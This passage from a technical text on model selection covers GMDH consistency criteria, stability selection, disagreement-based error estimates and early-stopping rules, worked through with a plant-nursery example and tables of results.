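‖Xθ̂_A − Xθ̂_B‖²

where X holds the values of the model's terms for all the cases in both parts. With the odd ages in A and the even ages in B, the nursery's ten plants give these results.

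| Polynomial | Coefficients | Average squared difference per plant |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 7.62 |
| Straight line | 2 | 0.76 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 1.20 |
| Cubic | 4 | 2.37 |
| Quartic | 5 | 12.6 |

The unbiasedness criterion also selects the line, as the regularity criterion did. Each quartic fits the five plants in its half exactly, but their predictions for a ten-week seedling differ by more than 8 cm.

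Anastasakis and Mort also list a coefficient version, which adds up the squared differences between the coefficients. Its scores depend on the units of the inputs. With age in weeks, the line scores 3.0 and the constant 7.6, so the criterion selects the line. With age in years, the slopes of the same two lines differ by about 10 cm a year, which raises the line's score to about 101, and the criterion selects the constant. The output version doesn't depend on the units of age because changing them doesn't change any prediction.

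### Why shared errors cancel

Neither version measures how far the models are from the observed outcomes. Two models can therefore agree closely because they are wrong in the same way.

Suppose the outcomes in A are y_A = X_Aθ + Z_Aγ + ε_A, where X_A holds the terms in the model, Z_A the useful terms it omits, and ε_A the noise. Least squares gives

θ̂_A = θ + (X_AᵀX_A)⁻¹X_AᵀZ_Aγ + (X_AᵀX_A)⁻¹X_Aᵀε_A

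The middle part is the error caused by the omitted terms. It depends on the inputs only through their moments, the sums of squares and products in X_AᵀX_A and X_AᵀZ_A. If each of these sums in A is the same multiple of the corresponding sum in B, θ̂_B has the same middle part, and subtracting one fit from the other cancels it.

Only noise is left. Over the cases used to fit it, a model with s coefficients has fitted values whose variances add up to σ²s. Each half-sample model predicts twice as many cases as it was fitted to, which makes 2σ²s. The noise in the two halves is independent, so the variances of the two models add:

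expected criterion = 4σ²s

The misfit b² doesn't appear in this formula, so each extra coefficient adds 4σ² even when the term is useful. Splitting the data unequally raises the total slightly, to 4.5σ²s when A holds two-thirds of the data.

For the running example, with 20 points, σ² = 1 and halves with matching inputs, the formula gives the following.

| Coefficients, s | Expected unbiasedness criterion | Expected error on new outcomes, refitted on 20 |
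|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.32 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 12 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 40 | 1.50 |

The criterion selects the empty model, which has the worst predictions in the table. The empty model would score zero on any data, since it predicts zero whichever half we fit it to. If we exclude it, the criterion selects the one-term model.

Anastasakis and Mort list a variant called the "absolutely stable" criterion, which also uses a fit to the whole sample. It multiplies the difference between the A fit and the whole-sample fit by the difference between the whole-sample fit and the B fit. When the halves have equal moments, the whole-sample fit lies midway between the other two, so the variant equals a quarter of the unbiasedness criterion and ranks the models in the same order.

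### Making the halves different

The criterion worked for the nursery because the plants in B were on average a week older than those in A. The constant fitted to B was therefore 2.76 cm higher than the one fitted to A, which showed that the model lacked a growth term. The next table uses the same ten plants and changes only the split. Its entries are average squared differences per plant.

| Ages in A | Ages in B | Constant | Line | Quadratic |
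|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 7.62 | 0.76 | 1.20 |
| 2, 3, 6, 7, 9 | 1, 4, 5, 8, 10 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 1.02 |
| 1 to 5 | 6 to 10 | 118 | 2.78 | 76.2 |

In the middle row, the mean ages of the two parts differ by only 0.2 weeks, and the unbiasedness criterion chooses the constant, a model in which seedlings don't grow. On the same split, the regularity criterion chooses the line, because the line's error on B is 1.15, compared with 45.7 for the constant.

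If the mean ages of the two halves differ by d weeks, omitting growth of 2 cm a week adds 10 × (2d)² to the constant's expected score, while the extra coefficient adds about 4 to the line's. The criterion therefore favours the line on average only if d is greater than about 0.32 weeks.

Dividing the sample at random doesn't solve the problem. If the inputs are independent normal variables, an omitted term acts like additional noise in both halves, and for large samples the expected criterion is close to 4(σ²+b²)s. A second term then lowers the expected score only if it removes more than half of the variance left by the first, whatever the sample size. In the running example, the second term removes 19 percent. With 10 points in each random half, the expected scores for one to four terms are about 6, 10, 16 and 24. Averaging the criterion over many random splits, which GMDH researchers have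 also suggested, would make the scores vary less without changing the order of their expected values.

Ivakhnenko advised making the two parts of the data as different as possible, because this gives the external criterion its deepest minimum. The last row of the table illustrates this, as the line's lead is far larger there than in the other two rows. His advice is hard to reconcile with a more common recommendation, which Anastasakis and Mort also report, that both parts should have similar properties and cover the system's whole operating range. Similar parts hide the errors that the unbiasedness criterion is meant to detect.

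Very different halves also cause problems. When A contains only young plants and B only old ones, each model has to extrapolate to the other half, and small errors in its coefficients become large errors in its predictions. The line's expected score is 33 with this split, compared with about 8 when the data are split into odd and even ages. The expected score rises far more steeply for a quadratic, so the criterion would probably reject a slight but real curve in the growth.

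Kondrashova (2015, in Russian) studied this match between criterion and split for data that satisfy a proportionality condition, using a separate criterion to choose how to divide the sample. Kondrashova proved, and confirmed in numerical experiments, that the coefficient version responds properly to noise only when the modeller maximises this division criterion. If a low value means that the two parts are alike, the result agrees with the algebra above and supports Ivakhnenko's advice.

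### Stepashko's objections and the combined criteria

In 1986 Stepashko published an analysis of the consistency criteria, as GMDH researchers call this family. Anastasakis and Mort summarise four shortcomings:

- The criteria tend to select oversimplified models.
- They discriminate poorly between candidates, because the score can have several local minima.
- Their choice is sensitive to how the modeller divides the data.
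- Several models can share the lowest score.

According to Stepashko, all four problems arise because the criteria ignore how well a model reproduces the original data. The 4σ²s result is an extreme case of oversimplification, and the nursery's middle split shows how sensitive the criteria are to the way the data are divided.

Shared minimum scores are a problem mainly when there is little noise. Without noise, every model that contains the four real terms of the running example scores zero. One remedy, which Ivakhnenko and Ivakhnenko include in their review, is to add artificial noise to the data. If its variance is τ², these complete models have expected scores of 4τ²s, and the smallest of them has the lowest. This works if the halves differ enough for the incomplete models to score worse. If the halves have proportional moments, the incomplete models also score zero without noise, and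 adding noise restores the preference for the empty model.

Another remedy is a combined criterion, which adds the regularity criterion with a small weight. Suppose we measure both per case and give the regularity criterion a weight of w. When the halves have matching inputs, a term that contributes c to the mean square lowers the expected sum only if

c > (σ²/n)(2 + 4/w)

In the running example, the threshold is 2.1 at w = 0.1, so no term qualifies. At w = 1 it is 0.3, and only the first term qualifies. With a very large weight, the threshold falls to 0.1, its value under the regularity criterion alone, which is already too high for the useful third term to qualify. So when the two halves match, adding the unbiasedness criterion can only make the choice worse. The review recommends the sum for low noise, where it does better. At σ² = 0.001 and w = 0.1, the threshold is 0.0021, and all four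 terms qualify.

Modellers can also apply the criteria one after another. Ivakhnenko recommended starting with the one that is less resistant to noise, which usually means screening the models for consistency and then ranking those that remain by regularity or a similar criterion. To decide how many models to keep after the screening, Stepashko proposed retaining every model whose consistency score is less than ten times the minimum.

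This rule corrects the choice on the nursery's middle split. The constant's score of 0.08 sets the limit at 0.78, the line passes with 0.55, and the regularity criterion then selects the line. The rule helps little in the running example. If the smallest candidate has one term, its expected score of 4 sets the limit at 40, so every model with up to nine coefficients passes and the regularity criterion chooses among them. If the empty model is a candidate, the limit is zero and no other model can pass.

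*Extended definition of the optimal model by the theory of discriminating criteria* states that almost every GMDH algorithm uses two criteria in sequence, one to find a few models close to the optimum and another to choose among them. Other researchers have combined three criteria, weighted to have about equal influence. Another approach keeps every model that no other model beats on all the criteria at once, but the modeller still has to pick one. Each scheme adds a weight, a cut-off or a final judgement that the data don't determine. In 1985 Ivakhnenko listed the excessive use of sequences of external criteria among the causes of inaccurate GMDH forecasts.

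### The balance of variables

For systems with several related outcomes, GMDH researchers have also used the balance-of-variables criterion, which measures agreement between two forecasts of an auxiliary function, usually a weighted sum of the outcomes. The modeller forecasts this function directly, computes it again from separate forecasts of the individual outcomes, and chooses the models for which the two results are closest. This comparison needs no observed outcomes, so the modeller can make it for future years as well as past ones. In their 1995 review, Ivakhnenko and Ivakhnenko also use the name "balance of variables" for the comparison between halves.

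Suppose the nursery forecasts each seedling's height and weight, and the auxiliary function is u = w₁ × height + w₂ × weight. If the models for height, weight and u are all least-squares fits with the same terms, forecasting u directly gives the same result as calculating it from the height and weight forecasts. This is true for any w₁ and w₂, however bad the models are, because a least-squares prediction is a weighted sum of the observed outcomes. The criterion can therefore distinguish only between sets of models with different terms.

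The weights then affect the result. A large w₁ makes errors in the height model count for more, and a large w₂ does the same for the weight model. Centimetres and grams have no natural conversion, so someone has to choose the weights. Van Zyl and colleagues made this objection in 1978. According to Anastasakis and Mort, they showed that the selected model depended on the form of the auxiliary function, and that even minor changes to the weights of the same function gave different results. They also found no good reason for the function to be linear. The objection is serious because GMDH researchers valued external criteria for removing the modeller's arbitrary choices.

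### Stability selection

*Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) later introduced a more reliable use of agreement between half-samples, as part of a general method for deciding which variables belong in a model. The modeller draws many random subsamples, each half the size of the full sample, and runs the same selection procedure on each. The final set contains the variables that the procedure selected in at least a chosen share π of the subsamples.

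This avoids the trap of the empty model by comparing which variables are selected instead of what the models predict. If the procedure has to select q variables each time, it can't achieve perfect agreement by selecting none. The method also comes with a guarantee. With p candidate variables, the expected number of useless variables in the final set is at most

q² / ((2π − 1)p)

With 1,000 candidates, ten selected each time and π = 0.9, the limit is 0.125. For the running example, with 20 candidates and four selected each time, it is 1, a much weaker guarantee. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) advises choosing π above one half and making q large enough for all the useful variables to be selected. But q is squared in the formula, so a large q quickly weakens the guarantee when there are few candidates.

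The original proof assumes that the useless variables are exchangeable, meaning roughly that the procedure is equally likely to select any of them, and that the procedure does at least as well as random guessing. Correlated inputs can easily violate the first assumption, since a useless variable correlated with a useful one is more likely to be selected than the others. *Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) removed both assumptions by using complementary pairs, in which each random half of the sample is paired with the other half. This repeats the A/B division of the unbiasedness criterion many times. The paper's guarantee covers a slightly different quantity, the number of selected variables that the procedure would rarely choose from a half-sample.

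Half-samples still make weak effects hard to find. With ten points, the third term of the running example lowers the training error by 0.16 on average, while the best of the 16 useless terms lowers it by 0.45. The third term would therefore seldom reach the threshold of being selected in 90 percent of half-samples. Two nearly identical inputs can also both miss the threshold, because the procedure picks one in some half-samples and the other in the rest. Light and temperature in the earlier example have a correlation of 0.98, so both might be left out even though at least one clearly matters.

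A stable set of variables may not predict best. *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) uses prediction loss to help choose the stable set, much as GMDH researchers added the regularity criterion to the unbiasedness criterion.

### Disagreement between two networks

In machine learning, researchers have used disagreement between models to estimate error rates without knowing the correct answers. In 2020 Nakkiran and Bansal trained pairs of classifiers on separate datasets of the same size and found that the share of new cases on which a pair disagreed nearly equaled their test error. If both classifiers have an error rate of ε, they could disagree on anywhere from 0 of the cases, if they make identical mistakes, to a share of 2ε, if they never err on the same case.

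In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found almost the same equality when both networks had the same training data. They trained classifiers on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and averaged the results over 100 networks for each type of difference.

| What differed between the two networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
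| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training data only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

When the networks share training data, disagreement underestimates the error by about three percentage points. The approximation also held with only 2,000 training pictures, though less closely. Disagreement was then within about 10 percent of the test error for networks trained on different data and within about 30 percent for networks trained on the same data.

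For choosing between models, it matters more whether disagreement ranks them correctly. Across networks with different widths, depths and other settings, the rank correlation between disagreement and test error was generally above 0.85. It fell to about 0.6 when the comparison was limited to networks trained with data augmentation (altered copies of the pictures), or to networks trained without it. At 0.6, disagreement puts about four in five pairs of networks in the right order.

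Jiang and colleagues proved that disagreement equals error on average if the networks are well calibrated as a group, meaning that when a share q of them predicts a class, that class is correct in a share q of such cases. If there are two possible classes and 80 percent of the networks predict the first, two networks drawn at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If the first class is correct in 80 percent of these cases, the average error is also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. If it is correct in only 60 percent, disagreement is still 0.32 but the average error is 0.44.

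Calibration addresses the weakness that made the unbiasedness criterion choose the empty model. *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) shows that expected disagreement equals the variance of the networks' predictions, and that test error equals half the sum of that variance and the squared bias. Disagreement therefore equals test error only when the squared bias equals the variance, and comparing the networks can't reveal the bias. Calibration guarantees this equality on average. Without calibration, disagreement can be far lower than test error. For example, networks that all assigned every CIFAR-10 picture to the same class would never disagree, but they would be wrong 90 percent of the time.

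It is hard to know whether the networks are calibrated. Kirsch and Gal (*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, 2022) point out that checking calibration on new data requires the correct labels, and anyone who has those can measure the error directly. They also tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration got worse as disagreement rose, even on ordinary test pictures. Calibration was worse overall on a dataset that included pictures from another source. The theoretical guarantee is weakest when the networks disagree a lot, which is when an estimate of the error is most useful.

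In Kirsch and Gal's results, test error still rose almost in a straight line with disagreement, though the two weren't necessarily equal, so disagreement may still be useful. They conclude that the measured calibration errors don't explain this regularity. Jiang and colleagues had acknowledged that their theory doesn't predict when calibration will be good, and that a single pair of networks gives a better estimate than the theory can explain.

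Developers can also reduce disagreement deliberately, for example to stop a product's predictions from changing each time they retrain it. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) studies ways to make independently trained models agree approximately without coordination. Averaging many networks is one simple way to make predictions more repeatable. Two such averages may agree on nearly every case but keep the errors their members share, so a low disagreement rate achieved this way is weak evidence of accuracy.

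*One Model, Two Precisions* (November 2026) tested a weaker form of disagreement, between copies of one small language model stored at different levels of numerical precision. The copies come from the same training run, so they share whatever errors it produced. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, adding four measures of disagreement to the model's own confidence improved the prediction of which answers were wrong (p < 0.001). Shuffling the disagreement measures between questions eliminated the gain.

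The gain was concentrated in the two tasks that the 0.6-billion-parameter model answered most accurately, at 66.8 and 49.8 percent. This may be because the model often guessed on harder tasks, and neither confidence nor disagreement can separate a wrong guess from a lucky one. But a 1.7-billion-parameter model didn't show the same pattern, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

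## When to stop adding complexity or training steps

An external criterion can also be used to decide when to stop a search. Multilayered GMDH builds a model layer by layer, and gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters step by step. Both fit the training part more closely the longer they run, so both need a stopping rule that ends the process when the external criterion stops improving.

### Adding layers until the held-out error rises

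The basic rule in multilayered GMDH is to add layers while the best polynomial's error on the held-out set B falls, and to stop when it rises. Galkin, in *Polynomial Neural Networks*, distinguishes this from "GMDH-type" programs, in which a human expert fixes the number of layers and the criterion only removes weak polynomials within each layer. After the original method stops adding layers, it removes the earlier polynomials that don't contribute to the final output.

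Held-out error may fall to a lower minimum after its first rise. This happens in the earlier example with light and temperature, because only the two inputs together improve the predictions.

Noise in the held-out part can also make the score rise, even when the expected score falls. In the running example, split into matching halves, adding the second term lowers the expected score on B, but the actual score still rises in about 29 percent of samples. In those samples, a modeller who stopped at the first rise would leave out a useful term.

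The combinatorial algorithm has a finite list of candidates, so it can keep searching after the held-out criterion rises and avoid stopping too early. A multilayered search has no largest model, and each layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, so it has to stop at some layer. It could still run a few layers past the first rise and go back to the layer with the lowest criterion value.

Sometimes the curve flattens instead of rising. Anastasakis and Mort report that this happens in multilayered algorithms that don't calculate remainders, the errors left over after each layer. This is probably because a polynomial in a new layer can pass one of its inputs through almost unchanged, so an extra layer does little harm. For this case, Ivakhnenko's group proposed the "left corner rule", under which the modeller chooses among the models of the last two layers, so a simpler model from the earlier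 layer can still be chosen. The rule makes the choice more subjective because the modeller has to decide which differences on a flat curve to ignore.

### Training steps as complexity

In gradient training, the model's form stays fixed and the number of steps plays the part of complexity. We can derive this exactly for least squares. Training starts with all the coefficients at zero and repeatedly moves them a little way in the direction that lowers the training error fastest. For the error ‖y − Xβ‖²/2n, one step of size η is

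β ← β + (η/n) Xᵀ(y − Xβ)

After a suitable rotation, each coefficient moves independently of the others. Let λ be the curvature of the training error along one of the rotated directions, which is large if the inputs vary a lot in that direction. Each step closes a fraction ηλ of the gap between the current coefficient and its least-squares value, leaving 1 − ηλ of it. After t steps, the coefficient has therefore reached the fraction

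f = 1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ

of its least-squares value, provided that ηλ is below 1. Strong directions, those with high curvature, get there first.

Suppose two directions have curvatures of 1 and 0.01, and each has a true coefficient of 1. They contribute 1 and 0.01 to the mean square of the outcome, like the first and fourth terms of the running example. A direction that contributes c adds c(1 − f)² + f²σ²/n to the expected error in predicting the average outcome. The first part is signal not yet learned, and the second is fitted noise. The results below use n = 20, σ² = 1 and η = 0.1.

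| Steps | Strong direction, f | Weak direction, f | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0100 |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 0.1526 |
| 29 | 95% | 3% | 0.0571 |
| 65 | 99.9% | 6% | 0.0589 |
| 182 | 100% | 17% | 0.0583 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 0.0713 |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 0.1000 |

Stopping after 29 steps gives slightly more than half the error of full training. By then the model has learned most of the strong direction and almost none of the weak one, whose signal is too small to offset the noise that fitting it would add. In the formula for optimism, the sum of the fractions learned replaces the number of coefficients, giving 2σ²(f₁ + f₂)/n. After 29 steps, f₁ + f₂ is 0.98, so the model fits about as much noise as an ordinary regression with one coefficient.

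Ridge regression shrinks the coefficients in a similar way, by penalising the sum of their squares. With a penalty weight of α, each coefficient is λ/(λ + α) times its least-squares value. In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) matched the two methods by setting α = 1/(ηt). They proved that, for very small steps, the stopped model's expected error in estimating the coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of the matching ridge model. When both methods have their best settings and the true coefficients have no preferred direction, the average ratio is between 1 and 1.22. In the example above, the best ridge model's error in predicting the average outcome is 0.0560, about 2 percent below that of the best stopped model.

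The table also shows a second, shallower dip at 182 steps, because each direction has its own best stopping time. *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation* (Prechelt, 1998) cites a 1991 proof that linear networks with n inputs and n outputs can have up to n such dips.

Early stopping does badly when the signal lies in a weak direction. In the light and temperature example, the two inputs nearly always move together, but the outcome depends on their difference, and the curvature along that difference is only 0.02. The model starts by fitting noise in the strong direction, which raises the expected error from 0.160 to 0.161 at the first training step. A rule that stopped at this first rise would leave the model untrained. The error peaks at 0.197 after 16 steps, then falls to 0.088 after about 717.

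### Prechelt's stopping rules

Held-out curves for real networks are much more jagged than these averages. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* shows one from a small network trained to classify glass. The curve had 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Its lowest point came at epoch 205. Training until epoch 400, instead of stopping soon after the first deep minimum at epoch 45, took about seven times as long and lowered the held-out error by 1.1 percent.

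Prechelt compared three families of rules. The first stops when the generalization loss exceeds a threshold. This is the percentage by which the held-out error now exceeds its lowest value so far:

GL = 100 × (current held-out error / lowest held-out error so far − 1)

The second family allows for how fast the training error is still changing, on the assumption that a rise early in training often reverses. It measures progress over a strip of five epochs:

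P = 1000 × (average training error in the strip / lowest training error in the strip − 1)

The quotient rule stops training when GL/P exceeds a threshold. If the held-out error has risen from 10.0 to 10.3, GL is 3. If the training error averaged 8.08 over the last five epochs and its lowest value was 8.00, P is 10 and the quotient is 0.3. A GL rule with a threshold of 2 would stop, while a quotient rule with a threshold of 0.5 would continue.

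The third family, UP, stops training when the held-out error has risen in a given number of successive strips, however small the rises. Under every rule, the final model is the one with the lowest held-out error, not the one when training stops.

The experiment covered 12 real prediction problems with 214 to 7,200 examples each, and 12 network designs. Prechelt split each dataset three times into 50 percent for training, 25 percent held out and 25 percent for the final test, and trained each network three times on each split. Prechelt applied 14 rules to each of the resulting 1,296 runs. The table gives five of these rules, with their training time and test error relative to GL with a threshold of 2.

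| Rule | Training time | Test error | Runs where no rule found a lower held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP, 2 rises | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| GL above 2 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| UP, 4 rises | 1.57 | 0.997 | 67% |
| GL above 5 | 2.01 | 0.991 | 77% |
| Quotient above 3 | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |

Switching from the fastest rule to the slowest quotient rule quadrupled the training time and lowered the test error by about 4 percent. Prechelt found only small systematic differences between the families and recommended fast rules unless a gain of that size justifies the longer training. The GL rules did badly on one problem, which included the only split made chronologically rather than at random.

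Most programs now use patience. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) describes this as stopping when the criterion hasn't improved on its best value for a set number of consecutive epochs, then keeping the best model seen. Patience resembles the UP rules, but a small recovery doesn't reset the count unless the error falls below its previous best. If the held-out error goes from 1.00 to 1.05, 1.03 and 1.04, training stops under a patience of three but continues under a rule that requires three successive rises, because the error fell once.

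### Which score to watch

For classifiers, held-out loss and held-out accuracy can be best at very different points in training. *StutterStigma-TR* (2026) describes a language model fine-tuned on a limited set of labelled Turkish texts to detect stigma about stuttering. Average held-out loss was lowest at epoch 4, but the average F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was highest at epoch 11. The F1 score had changed little since the early epochs, so the choice between the two epochs mattered less than the gap suggests.

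Loss and accuracy can diverge because loss depends on how confident a wrong answer is. If a model lowers the probability it gives to a misclassified case's correct class from 0.2 to 0.01, the loss on that case rises from 1.6 to 4.6, but it still counts as one error. A few such cases can raise the average loss even as the model gets more of the other cases right.

In *Switchcraft* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a small language model to route requests between AI models, and stopped training when a measure of routing accuracy had not improved for three epochs. Across 20 runs with different random seeds, training stopped between epochs 10 and 14. The held-out loss was lowest at epoch 4 or 5, but the F1 score rose slightly after that and levelled off at about 0.91. O'Neill and colleagues saw a similar divergence in the fine-tuning runs described earlier, where the held-out loss on harder tasks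 rose by 40 to 120 percent between the second and eighth passes.

Apicella and colleagues tested several scores on 26 tabular datasets and two image collections and found that none was best in every setting. When they trained for the full number of epochs and then chose a model, choosing by the target measure, such as accuracy, often worked as well as or better than choosing by held-out loss. When the same score also determined when to stop, the target measure sometimes did worse. One possible reason is that accuracy on a small held-out part can stay unchanged for several epochs, so the patience runs out while the model is still improving.

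### When stopping does not pay

When data are plentiful, holding out cases to decide when to stop training loses more accuracy than early stopping gains, because those cases could have been used for training. Amari, Murata and colleagues (1997), in *Asymptotic Statistical Theory of Overtraining and Cross-Validation*, analysed networks that can represent the true relationship and have many more training examples than parameters. In this setting, even stopping at the ideal moment would bring an expected gain no greater than that from removing half a parameter.

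Their argument is geometric. Near the end of training, the parameters move in a nearly straight line towards their final estimate. In about half of all cases, they approach it from the side away from the true values, so stopping early leaves them farther from those values. In the other half, they pass closer to the true values before reaching the final estimate. With many parameters, though, the line is usually almost perpendicular to the direction of the true values, so the improvement is slight.

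If the modeller holds out a share q of the n cases and stops at the lowest held-out error, the expected log loss of a network with s parameters exceeds the lowest possible loss by about

(2s − 1)/(4(1 − q)n) + 1/(4qn)

The first term grows with q because fewer cases remain for training. The second shrinks as q grows because a larger held-out part gives a less noisy stopping point. The sum is lowest at q = 1/(1 + √(2s − 1)), or about 1/√(2s) for large networks. With 100 parameters, the best share to hold out is 7 percent of the data. The excess loss is then about 57/n, compared with 50/n for training on everything without early stopping. Holding out 20 percent would raise it to about 63/n.

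Amari, Murata and colleagues, in *Statistical Theory of Overtraining*, checked this in simulations of a network with 108 parameters. Above about 30 examples per parameter, full training on all the data did best. With fewer examples, held-out stopping reduced the error considerably. Modern networks rarely have 30 examples per parameter, so the result is no reason to stop using early stopping for them. (Some of these networks also improve again after their test error has risen, as described earlier, and a stopping rule can miss that second descent.)

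The 1997 paper also warns that splitting the data has "serious disadvantages" when there are only about as many examples as parameters, because it removes scarce information from the training set. The paper recommends penalizing the coefficients or using k-fold cross-validation instead.

A small held-out set also makes the stopping time vary widely. In *Geometry of Early Stopping in Linear Networks*, Dodier fixed one training set of 20 cases and one starting point, then generated 1,000 held-out sets of 20 cases each. With 288 of them, the held-out error rose immediately, so training stopped at the starting point. With 701, training stopped partway through, and with 11 it never stopped. Dodier also showed that the most probable stopping point is the same for a small held-out set as for an unlimited one, but adding held-out cases reduces the scatter around it.

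Using held-out data to decide when to stop fine-tuning a language model can add little. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied 75 training runs on small datasets, mostly of mathematics problems, and saved a copy of the model every 25 steps. Choosing the copy with the lowest held-out loss gave a test accuracy 0.76 percentage points lower than keeping the last copy.

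Choosing by the accuracy of the model's held-out answers worked better. In 60 of the mathematics runs, using about 300 held-out examples instead of 32 raised test accuracy by 0.32 points. But even with 300, accuracy was only 0.01 points higher than with the last copy (95 percent confidence interval −0.33 to 0.35). All the runs had preset lengths of 249 to 756 steps, so these results support keeping the last copy of a fairly short run, not training indefinitely.

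### Stopping without a held-out part

For least squares, a modeller can decide when to stop without held-out data by using Cp with the sum of the fractions f in place of the number of coefficients. This needs an estimate of the noise variance and doesn't carry over directly to deep networks, so researchers have looked for other signals in the training process.

*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) introduces LabelWave, which tracks how a network's predictions change during training. *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (2025) proposes stopping where the alignment between a network's gradients and its weights peaks after the first 10 percent of training. For one of the two image networks tested, this gave better test accuracy than holding out 1 percent of the data. In the same comparison, LabelWave and another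 rule never stopped the second network early on ImageNet, a large image dataset.

These tests used large datasets, where holding out some data still leaves plenty for training. *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* (2025) is closer to the small-sample problem. Its stopping rule tracks correlations between neurons' activities, and it matched or outperformed held-out stopping, particularly when training data were limited. *GradES* (2025) instead tracks the gradients of each weight matrix and stops updating each matrix once it converges. This saves computing time, but convergence on the training data alone doesn't show that a model will predict well.

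Data from elsewhere can replace a held-out set, though they may mislead. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) studies image classifiers fine-tuned on a few pictures per class. Accuracy on those pictures was highest after the last epoch, but accuracy on related pictures retrieved from outside was highest after the first, because fine-tuning made the model worse on them. The researchers therefore combined the two scores to select a compromise.

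A pretrained model usually needs few epochs. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) attributes this to the model starting close to the target and to errors accumulating as training continues. The theory gives an optimal stopping time, but nobody can compute it directly in practice.

*Practical Fine-Tuning of Autoregressive Models on Limited Handwritten Texts* (Kohút and Hradiš, 2025) compares rules for when to stop training on very small samples. Kohút and Hradiš adapted a pretrained handwriting recogniser to 27 writers, using between 1 and 256 lines from each, in 2,430 training runs. They tried stopping when the model made no errors on the training lines, choosing the number of epochs by four-fold cross-validation, using a number of epochs or a training-loss threshold taken from the other 26 writers, and always training for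 20 epochs.

Using the number of epochs that worked for other writers gave the best results by a small margin, and with 64 lines or more the differences were negligible. Kohút and Hradiš still preferred stopping at zero training errors, because it needs no extra runs and no data from other writers. Training somewhat beyond that point improved the results further, probably because the model was also trained on blurred and partly masked copies of each line, which it could still learn from. They warn that the 20-epoch optimum may be specific to these writers, and that anyone using a different model, learning rate or dataset would have to find the number again.

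## How much the result depends on the split

A model that classifies 80 percent of all cases correctly can easily score 73 or 87 percent on 30 held-out cases, because the standard error of the score is √(0.8 × 0.2/30), or about 7 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 1,600 held-out cases.

The difference between two models' scores on the same cases usually varies less than either score, because a case that is hard to predict usually raises both errors. In the running example, with ten points in A and ten in B at matching inputs, the two-term model's score on B averages 1.27, with a standard deviation of about 0.59. If the three-term model's score varied independently, the difference between the two would have a standard deviation of more than 0.8, but it is only 0.29 because the models share most of their errors. The expected difference is still much smaller,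 at 0.0375, so the choice from a single split is almost random. The two-term model gets the better score in 51 percent of samples.

### The error, the ranking and the chosen model

A new split can change the estimated error, the ranking of the candidates or the model chosen, and one can change without the others. Suppose the nursery holds out every third seedling, as some GMDH users do with their data. It can start with the first, second or third seedling, which gives three possible splits.

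| Ages held out | Line's error on them | Quadratic's error on them | Line's growth rate, fitted on the rest (cm a week) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 6, 9 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 2.09 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 2.13 | 2.47 | 2.20 |
| 1, 4, 7, 10 | 1.44 | 1.64 | 1.96 |

The line's estimated error varies fivefold between splits, but the line beats the quadratic in every split. The nursery then refits the line to all ten plants, so it gets the same model whichever split it used.

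In the running example, the ranking is unstable, but choosing wrongly between the two-term and three-term models makes the refitted model only about 0.01 worse. Instability matters more when candidates with similar scores make different predictions or suggest different causes. In Kondo's test, for example, changing only the split added an irrelevant input to the model.

### Ways of dividing the data

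A random split gives every case the same chance of being held out, but in a small sample it can put most of the rare or extreme cases in one part. Stratified splitting prevents this for classes by giving both parts the same proportion of each class.

*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) measured how much stratification helps on images of lymph-node tissue, half of them showing cancer. Stratification left the variance of the scores essentially unchanged for three convolutional networks. It halved the variance of single-split accuracy for a fourth, which had learned so little that it often gave nearly the same answer for every image. A network that gives every image the same answer has an accuracy equal to that class's share of the held-out part, and stratification fixes that share.

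Anastasakis and Mort describe several other divisions used in GMDH: alternating points between the two parts, assigning points at random, and splitting by variance so that each part gets a mix of low-variance and high-variance data. They also report Sarychev's proof that the regularity criterion depends on the division, so the best inputs for one division need not be best in general.

Using the outcomes to balance the two parts can bias the score. Suppose 20 outcomes are pure noise around a constant, with σ² = 1, and the model is the average of A. With random halves of ten, its expected score on B is 1.10. If the modeller instead chooses halves with equal averages, the average of A is also the average of the whole sample, and the squared distances of all 20 outcomes from it add up to 19 in expectation. Averaged over both halves, each held out in turn, the expected score is 19/20, or 0.95.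 This equals the expected training error of the constant on the full sample, so balancing has removed the penalty that the held-out part should provide. The true error of the constant refitted to all 20 outcomes is 1.05.

Designed splits can also use only the inputs. The best-known method, which R. W. Kennard and L. A. Stone published in 1969, starts the training part with the two cases that lie farthest apart. It then repeatedly adds the case whose nearest training case is farthest away. For the nursery, it picks ages 1 and 10, then 5, 3 and 7 if ties go to the younger plant. Ages 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9 form the held-out part.

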